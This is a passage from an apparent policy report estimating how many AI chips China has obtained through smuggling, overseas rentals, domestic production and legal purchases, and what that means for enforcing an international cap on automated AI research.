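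Nvidia has mainly answered critics by saying that smuggling does not work very well. A spokesperson told Gerut in May that diverting large, complex systems was "a recipe for failure", because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted products. The spokesperson also said that Nvidia's checks had led to prosecutions. Compliance checks have stopped some deals. In one case, an unnamed company's controls blocked a group's order for 750 servers worth $170 million, and the group's next attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

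The argument that smuggled servers are of little use without Nvidia's support is less convincing, because buyers pay well above the normal price for them and companies keep ordering hundreds at a time. Repairs and software updates may be harder to get, which would somewhat lower the useful output of 660,000 H100e, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Nvidia's critics say it should have noticed the smuggling earlier. According to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials have reportedly found gaps in its checks on customers. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, sees at least a massive compliance failure. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered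 that he could not be accountable for whom his customers sold to. That may fairly describe the company's legal duties, but it also means that a regulator cannot rely on Nvidia's sales records to locate the chips.

The new tracking software could help with this. CNAS proposed a similar system in 2025, in which owners would regularly prove that their chips were not in China. Dummy servers could not pass this test. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to do more to track chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). But tracking would do little about the chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install the software.

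### What is known about 2026

No comparable estimate exists for 2026. McGuire thought the most important purpose of the December hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, but Huang did not provide a number. Prosecutions give only a partial picture. In early October, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors had indicted nine people over alleged exports of AI servers, according to *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides* (Prior, 2026).

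Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If it continued at the 2025 rate, the cumulative total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of 2026. If it halved, the total would be about 900,000, and if it tripled again, about 2.1 million.

A slowdown seems more likely than another tripling. Investigators have broken up several of the largest known operations, and the United States has allowed more legal sales, which gives buyers less reason to pay smugglers. Since November 16, exporters have needed a license to ship AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, so a front company in one of those countries can no longer order them as freely as Super Micro's customer did. The license requirement came too late to affect most of the year.

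Legal sales may add more to China's computing than smuggling does. Appel (2026) reports in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* that a House committee found Nvidia had, with the Commerce Department's approval, sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military. The US government at least has records of these sales. The total is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips through 2025, though the licensed chips may be weaker models.

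### Hidden from Washington or from every government

A smuggled chip may still be registered. Exporting it broke American law, but the buyer in China may own it legally and use it openly. The universities in the C4ADS study bought theirs through contracts in government records. An electrical appliance company ordered servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, an order large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Buyers like these had little reason to hide the chips from Beijing. A company that wants to make full use of thousands of chips will also usually need a data center with a large power connection.

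Many smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centers that the Chinese government could find if it wanted to. This is an inference from how people buy and sell the chips, because the published estimates don't count the data centers that hold them.

If China did not join a cap, the cap would not apply to chips smuggled into the country, whether or not Beijing knew where they were. These chips would add a lot to uncapped capacity, because smuggling raised China's AI computing at the end of 2025 by roughly half, from about 1.2 million H100 equivalents to 1.9 million.

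If China joined the coalition, Beijing could order owners to declare their smuggled chips, and the cap would apply to those chips like any others. Owners might resist, since a declaration could give American prosecutors evidence against their suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for past smuggling, and Washington might have to accept that the chips would stay in China.

The other governments would also have to judge whether the declaration was complete. Suppose Beijing declared 290,000 smuggled H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The other governments could not tell from the estimates whether this was the full number or left out another 1.3 million, enough for about 33,000 daily allotments. An incomplete declaration might not be a lie, because Beijing may not know about every chip that a private dealer has sold. But a government that wanted a secret project could exploit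 the same uncertainty.

American records could narrow the gap somewhat. Server makers should know the serial numbers of the machines they sold to a front company, and inspectors could ask Beijing to account for each one. This would work best for the cases investigators already know about, which involve at most 282,000 H100e. For the rest, perhaps nobody outside the smuggling networks knows which sales to check.

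### How concentrated the chips are

The chips leave the legitimate market through a few large channels but seem to spread among many buyers and sellers once they are in China. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Many sellers handled only dozens a month, but the Financial Times found that one company, Gate of the Era, had sold about $400 million worth in 2025.

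Even most of the small orders would exceed the threshold of 16 H100e in MIRI's draft treaty, as would a single server with eight B200s. Finding the owners without Beijing's help would be much harder. Satellites could probably find most of the sites if the 660,000 H100e were split among 66 sites of 10,000 each, but if they were split among 2,200 sites of 300 each, every site would be far too small to find reliably.

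The amount of AI research the chips could support also depends on how concentrated they are. If one developer controlled all 660,000 H100e and used half of them for experiments, the earlier production function implies that its research would go about five times as fast as that of a company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 H100e for experiments. A developer with a tenth of the chips would go about half as fast as that company. Both estimates barely change whether *ρ* is −0.2 or 0. Real leading companies are bigger than the one in this comparison, so both estimates are too high relative to them.

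The developer could start with an open model instead of stealing one. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, would just fit in the memory of one eight-chip B200 server, and two servers would leave plenty of spare memory. Chinese AI developers also badly want Nvidia's chips. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained with Chinese chips. Some of the smuggled chips have therefore probably gone to companies that know how to use them for AI research.

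A developer would need about 130,000 H100e, a fifth of the estimated total, to match the company in the example. The front company in the Super Micro case allegedly bought slightly more than that in two years. Prosecutors have not said publicly whether those servers went to a few large buyers in China or to hundreds of small ones.

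## Chips rented through third countries

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them in Malaysia or Japan and run its programs on them over a network. This is called remote access, and until November 2026 US export law generally allowed it. Renting poses a different problem for an inference cap than smuggling does, because a regulator may know where the chips are and who owns them but not who uses them or for what.

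### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and located about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers.

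Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The missing chips may well have been in storage, since builders often finish data centers late, but that would have meant leaving about $1.7 billion of equipment idle, based on Megaspeed's average price.

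Epoch AI estimated that the missing chips had the computing power of 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia located were a similar mix, they came to about 190,000 H100e. That is enough for about 4,800 daily allotments of 40 H100e, the amount one OpenAI researcher used to run agents.

Reuters has since reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that they cover US$13.3 billion (S$16.7 billion) in contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware. That is nearly three times the value of the known imports, so some of the orders may never have arrived. Two of the largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore: a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems and a $2.12 billion deposit for 615. Both come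 to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests racks of 72 chips. If so, the smaller transaction was for about 72,000 H100e and the larger for about 100,000.

Several investigations are under way. The Commerce Department began one in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's authorities. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Megaspeed said on November 12 that it was examining its own export practices (The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). On November 23 Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over possible diversion of equipment. Alibaba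 disputes Apex's listing and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

### Known chips, unknown users

The contract approvals are the kind of document an auditor would hope to find, but they do not identify the end users of the computing power, establish whether Chinese companies used it remotely, or show that any hardware reached China. Apex could have rented the machines for Alibaba's model developers, for the company's online shops or for customers of its cloud business. An inference cap would restrict the developers if they ran automated researchers, but there would be no reason to restrict the shops.

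Large cloud companies have not been much more forthcoming. A writer for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* asked all four major American providers what share of their computing serves companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. If providers track the figure at all, they do not share it publicly or, as far as the author knows, with the US government, according to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

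### What US law allows

For years, US export controls depended mainly on where a chip was rather than where its user was. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that data centers could therefore rent chips to customers in countries to which shipping the same chips required a license.

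In May 2026, Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and licenses for the older H200 reportedly allowed each customer at most 75,000. But King found no limit on how many of either chip they could rent. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s, the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which describes the deal, stressed that such rentals were neither secret nor illicit. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted technology through cloud services in other countries.

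The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, but the government never implemented it. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access.

The executive branch acted first, when BIS announced an interim rule on November 16, 2026, that took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the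 number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, so 12 million is about 760 H100s, or 19 daily allotments.

That limit is fairly strict, because it seems to apply to all of a data center's customers from those countries combined, and data centers that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese developer who wanted 100,000 H100e without triggering the license requirement would need to rent from about 130 unlinked data centers. Automated researchers could work in that many places, but arranging 130 rentals would attract far more attention than one. The threshold could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

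BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by companies in the listed countries. A data center would therefore have to recognize Apex as part of Alibaba, even though Apex is a Singapore company. The license requirement does not depend on what the customer runs, apart from an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

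The rule also created a license requirement for chip exports to Singapore and four other countries, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the government receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The rule has two weaknesses as a model for a cap. BIS describes it as covering overseas data centers, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States would seem to escape it. The rule also relies mainly on restricting the supply of chips. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That gives a provider that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips a strong reason to comply, but a company set up to serve a single Chinese customer has much less to lose if it already has all the chips it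 needs.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Published estimates run from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Both figures are King's, and they differ so much because they measure different things. The upper bound is all the computing that anyone could rent, so Chinese companies would be renting that much only if they were the market's only customers. To calculate it, King starts with about 20 million H100e of AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. King then subtracts the chips that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers, which leaves 11 million, and lowers the total to 9 million after a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers.

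The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to this sum, if the reports are accurate. The true number could be lower if some of the reported data centers are not yet running, or higher if many rentals have gone unreported.

ChinaTalk also started from known projects. Its largest source of uncertainty is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate also includes ranges for other sites in Asia, Europe and the United States, and a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered. ChinaTalk ran a simulation that drew these quantities at random 200,000 times, but the multiplier is still a guess, and ChinaTalk calls this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties". The simulation gave a median of 1.03 million H100e and a range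 of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

| Estimate | H100e rented | Daily allotments of 40 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | 17,000 |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1.03 million | 26,000 |
| King, upper bound | 9 million | 225,000 |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated China's total computing power from what its AI companies would need to train and serve their models. The estimate, in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, was about 2.8 million H100e, the same total the first analyst had found by counting chips. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished. Their agreement makes the total more believable, but it is weak evidence of how many chips are rented, because the first analyst could have overcounted rented chips and undercounted others.

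Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. ChinaTalk's median estimates, 1.03 million rented and 452,000 smuggled H100e, add up to about 52% of its total. Using Epoch AI's higher median of 660,000 for smuggling would raise that share. Someone who combined two sources could easily count some chips twice, though. For example, Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips count as smuggled if they went to China and as rentable if they were in a Malaysian warehouse.

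### What a developer could do with rented chips

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and data centers abroad. That delay should matter little, because the chips that train a model together are all in the same building, and only instructions, data and results travel between the building and China. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article suggested that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

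Delay matters even less for automated researchers, because an agent that works on a problem for six hours is barely slowed if its instructions take a tenth of a second to arrive. The developer can also load its own unreleased weights onto the rented machines, so the models would be as good as the best in China and somewhat better than open-weight models.

If a single developer had 190,000 H100e, roughly Megaspeed's located stock, and again used half of its chips for experiments, the same production function implies that it would progress about 1.5 times as fast as the company in the earlier examples. No public evidence suggests that one developer had all of those chips.

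### Cutting off a customer

A smuggled chip stays in China even after the authorities catch the smuggler, but the owner of a rented chip keeps it in a data center and can close the customer's account in minutes. The customer would keep any weights and research results it had already copied to China, but it could not continue the research on the rented chips. A cap could therefore cut a developer off from hundreds of thousands of H100e without anyone having to find or seize a chip.

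This works only where the provider is willing to act or a government can compel it. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, neither Nvidia nor an American regulator could switch off those servers.

Providers would first have to know their customers. Checking a company's registration would not be enough, since both Apex and Megaspeed are Singapore companies. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's office there in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of its directors were based in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. An inspector would need to look at loans, prepayments and directors as well as share ownership.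 The inspector would also need to compare records across providers, in case a customer had spread its rentals among them.

The provider would also have to find out what the chips were doing, unless the coalition cut off everyone outside it. A complete cutoff would be much easier to enforce, because the provider would only need to know who the customer was. But it would also stop a great deal of harmless work, and the exception for recommendation systems suggests that the US government is unwilling to accept that. Customers could abuse any such exception, for example by renting chips for a recommendation system and later using them for AI research. The November rule covers such changes of use, but a provider could enforce it only by monitoring the work throughout the contract. Customers could easily falsify logs they controlled, so the provider would need its own measurements.

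Rentals could weaken a cap even inside the coalition, because some AI companies also rent out chips. If those rentals counted toward the AI Futures Project's proposed 70% minimum for outside customers, a company could comply by renting chips to a foreign developer that used them for the same research the cap restricts at home. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to whoever ultimately uses the chips.

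Finally, the host country has to cooperate, or at least not obstruct. Its government can demand a local company's records and send inspectors, as Singapore did with Megaspeed, but it may be reluctant to because rentals are lucrative. The Carnegie Endowment expects the Southeast Asian data center market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and much of the region's computing will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Canceling those contracts could leave providers with large debts and empty buildings. BIS has said it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion. Offering compensation, or finding other customers for the same chips, might persuade some governments at lower cost.

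The timing of a cutoff also matters. As long as Chinese developers depend on rented chips, the countries that host the chips can slow the developers' research at short notice. If the November rule ends most rentals in 2027, the developers will have time to switch to Chinese or smuggled chips before any cap begins, and whoever sets the cap would have lost the part of China's computing that was easiest to control.

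## Countries outside a coalition

A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips abroad can still use chips in China, where American officials cannot close its account or read its logs. Any cap short of a worldwide agreement leaves some countries beyond its reach. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a starting point for measuring their computing power. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

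### What each coalition leaves out

Epoch AI traced the chips mainly through customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that this works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of them cross a border on the way to the buyer. China has about 18% of the chips by number. Its share of computing power is lower because it relies on weaker chips, partly because of export controls.

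A cap in the United States alone would leave out 28% of the world's computing power, and one that also covered China would leave out 18%. America's allies would add little. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share below 5% and finds that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation.

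The table applies these shares to a world total of 20 million H100e, Epoch AI's approximate figure for the end of 2025.

| Members | Share left out | H100e left out | Daily allotments of 40 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | 5.6 million | 140,000 |
| United States and EU | At least 23% | 4.6 million | 115,000 |
| United States and China | 18% | 3.6 million | 90,000 |
| United States, China and EU | At least 13% | 2.6 million | 65,000 |
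| Every country except China | 10% | 2.0 million | 50,000 |

Most of these chips serve customers and belong to many owners, so no single project could use them all. In the last row, however, one government has authority over all the chips the coalition leaves out.

A purely American cap would also reduce American companies' research relative to China's. Under the 15% limit that Larsen and Dean proposed, capabilities research in the United States could use at most 11% of the world's computing power (15% of the country's 72% share), about as much as China has for all purposes. Under the AI Futures Project's 5% limit, it could use at most 3.6%. Chinese developers would then do more AI research than American ones if they used just over a third of China's chips for it.

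### Location, ownership and use

The 72% refers to chips inside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the five companies also run data centers in other countries, and other companies own many of the chips in the United States. Epoch AI's ownership data do not include the locations of each company's chips, so a regulator cannot use them to work out how much American-owned computing is abroad.

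Users are different again. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, and Epoch AI credits those chips to the cloud companies. China's share therefore depends heavily on the method of counting:

- By owner, it was just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled chips.
- By location, it is about 10%.
- By use, it is about 14%, if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100e, including what they rent abroad.

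For an inference cap, the share by use is the best guide to how much research outsiders could do. The other two shares indicate which government could stop them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions in their classification, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a site is enough to give a government control.

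If an American company owned a data center in Malaysia, the US government could fine the company for breaking a cap, but Malaysia could refuse entry to American inspectors or take over the building. The cap would reliably cover that data center only if both governments supported it.

### How much computing China has

ChinaTalk's first analyst reached 2.8 million H100e by adding up four sources, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

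| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The first three rows add up to 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9% of the world's 20 million, close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimated from customs records. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. Official Chinese figures point to a similar amount. According to Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia has 277 exaflops of AI computing (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), roughly 17% of the national total. If those are 16-bit operations, China has the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s.

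The second analyst estimated China's total from the work its chips do. ChinaTalk's demand-side article estimates that serving all of China's AI users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so serving them requires 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. The analyst then assumed that only a fifth of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since many are in transit, newly installed or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, compared with the 2.7 million that the article gives as the first analyst's total.

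The estimate depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use. If a tenth are in use, the total is 5.6 million, and if three tenths are, it is 1.9 million. The analyst admits that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A fifth is a guess, but if it is roughly right, China has a large reserve of idle chips. Its government could use them to add many automated researchers before buying or making any new chips.

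Counting in H100e also understates China's inference capacity. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but reads its memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they add only 224,000 H100e to its total. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would be 4.1 million instead of 2.8 million.

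### What Huawei can add

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be about a quarter of Nvidia's sales by number of chips, but less than 4% by computing power.

The immediate limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggled parts.

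Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Its memory shortage should have eased by then, but its processors would be further behind Nvidia's. Their Chinese manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing transistors, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

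Huawei does better at inference, where memory speed matters more. Its Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed but reads memory about as fast. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, about three times its share measured by arithmetic speed.

Software also affects how useful Chinese chips are. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, and it returned to Nvidia chips for that job. Running a finished model is easier. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference, on a schedule that depends on how fast Huawei can make them. Counted as half an H100 each, these chips would supply about 2,000 daily allotments.

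Huawei already runs a data center of about that size in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and it should reach about 104,000 by the end of December. The August figure is about 7% of the computing in SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI used satellite images, including signs of moving fans on the cooling towers, to work out when each building began operating.

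The production function from the earlier sections implies that a developer using half of Horinger for experiments and half for automated researchers would do research about 0.6 times as fast as the example company, which has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 H100e for experiments. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a larger Chinese site nearby, which ByteDance may be using, has 123,000 H100e and will have 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. If a developer split 388,000 H100e the same way, with 40 for each researcher, it would have almost twice the example company's experiment compute and nearly five times its researchers. Its research would go about three times as fast as the example company's, though leading American companies have far more compute than the example company.

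Comparing only the largest sites can make China's AI computing capacity look smaller than it is. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the roughly 60 largest sites in operation or under construction are in China, but those sites account for 27% of the world's AI computing. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that published data on Chinese clusters are a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

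### The Gulf states and other hosts

Some countries with few chips today are building quickly. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a large AI data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. Their financial model ranks the UAE and the United States as the most attractive places to build, mainly because data centers can open sooner there. For a 100-megawatt American data center, a year of delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price would.

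These rankings could change quickly. The 22-month figure does not account for the war in Iran, and a delay of a year and a half would drop the UAE to fourth place. India would rise from fifth to second if it could build a year faster. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not stop the worldwide expansion but could delay new data centers and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

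Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips in the Gulf, but estimates of each region's share of the world's computing give an upper limit. The countries outside the United States, China and the EU have roughly 13% to 18% between them. Britain, Canada, India, Japan and Southeast Asia account for part of this, so the Gulf states must have considerably less. The share held outside the United States is also shrinking. In the first half of 2026, the United States took 78% of new computing, according to 何, leaving 22% for all other countries, compared with 28% since 2022.

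The United States has considerable influence over AI chips in the Gulf because it controls their export there. In 2023 it extended its licensing rules for these chips to more countries, notably the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as a guest explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. It has since made AI partnerships with both. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a general framework for such partnerships instead of one-off deals. Such a framework could make compliance with an inference cap a condition of every license.

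The United States has the most influence over a country before the chips arrive. A threat to withhold the next generation has little effect on a government that already has all the chips it needs or expects the supply to end anyway, and the same is true of companies that rent out chips.

### Chips that exist and chips still to come

A country cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has, but their share of the world total shrinks quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant.

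The world's total computing capacity has grown at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 should grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026. If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year and a country outside the coalition gets no new chips, its share after *t* years is its starting share divided by 2.5^*t*. A country that starts with 10% would have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

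China's computing would keep growing, because it makes its own chips. The table assumes that every other country joins a coalition at the end of 2026 and sells China nothing. China starts with 5 million H100e and makes another million a year. The coalition limits capabilities research to 15% of its computing, and either keeps buying chips at the current rate of growth or stops buying them.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
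|---|---|---|---|
| China's total, H100e | 5 million | 6 million | 7 million |
| Coalition's research share if it keeps buying | 6.8 million | 17 million | 42 million |
| Coalition's research share if it stops buying | 6.8 million | 6.8 million | 6.8 million |
| China's share of the world total if the coalition keeps buying | 10% | 5% | 2.4% |
| China's share of the world total if the coalition stops buying | 10% | 12% | 13% |

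The 5 million figure for China is probably too high, because reaching it would have required China to add about 3 million H100e in 2026, and Huawei made less than a third of that. With a lower figure, China's total would pass the coalition's research share later, but the coalition would still face the same dilemma. If it keeps buying chips, it stays far ahead of China, but its capabilities research grows 2.5-fold a year despite the cap. The cap holds research down only if the coalition stops buying, and then China catches up.

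A compromise would be to keep buying chips but reserve the new ones for customers. The coalition could then switch them to research if it found that China was pulling ahead. This could deter China only if the switch were fast and China knew about it. The arrangement would also make the cap easier to abandon.

Old chips fall behind new ones even faster at inference than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because new chips have improved more at this work than in arithmetic speed. At that rate, a country that had 10% of this capacity and got no new chips would have about 2% a year later.

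But a shrinking share does not reduce the number of AI researchers a country can run. With 5 million H100e, China could supply 125,000 daily allotments however many chips the United States bought. If a software explosion takes a year or less, most of the chips that matter will already exist when it starts, so an export ban imposed then would do little.

### Controlling the supply chain

A coalition could restrict finished chips, the memory inside them or the machines that make them. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that the G7 and its partners dominate both chips and cloud computing. Much of their strength in chips is in countries that have few AI data centers, so a coalition that recruited members only for their data centers would miss some of the countries it needs most. South Korea adds almost nothing to a coalition's share of computing,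 but its companies Samsung and SK Hynix made the memory in Huawei's best chip of 2025. TSMC in Taiwan made that chip's processors.

Restricting China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the best way to limit its AI chip production for now. Epoch AI considered an implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about 11 million H100 chips that year, only 11% of Nvidia's output. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work but last longer, because China will probably need until after 2030 to build a substitute for the most advanced ones.

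China could retaliate. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. Both sides could do a lot of damage, which might make a coalition reluctant to start but also gives China a reason to negotiate.

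Critics argue that export controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called China's shift to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huang has an interest in selling to China, but Epoch AI describes a plausible way that controls could help Huawei. The controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, the developers find the flaws, and Huawei fixes them and designs better chips for the next models.

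China's dependence on foreign AI chips fell from 90% in 2021 to less than 60% in 2025 and may fall to 25% within about five years, according to Morgan Stanley figures quoted in the Chip Briefing newsletter's *Weekly*. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because dependence falls both when Huawei makes more chips and when Nvidia sells fewer, and Nvidia's official sales to China paused in 2025.

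Beijing also wants its own chip industry, whatever Washington does. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters in describing about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. If China limits foreign chips even when the United States allows them, relaxing the controls would slow Huawei less than the critics expect.

Relaxing export controls would also give China more computing power sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government worried about a software explosion in the next few years should care more about those exports than about the quality of Huawei's chips in 2032.

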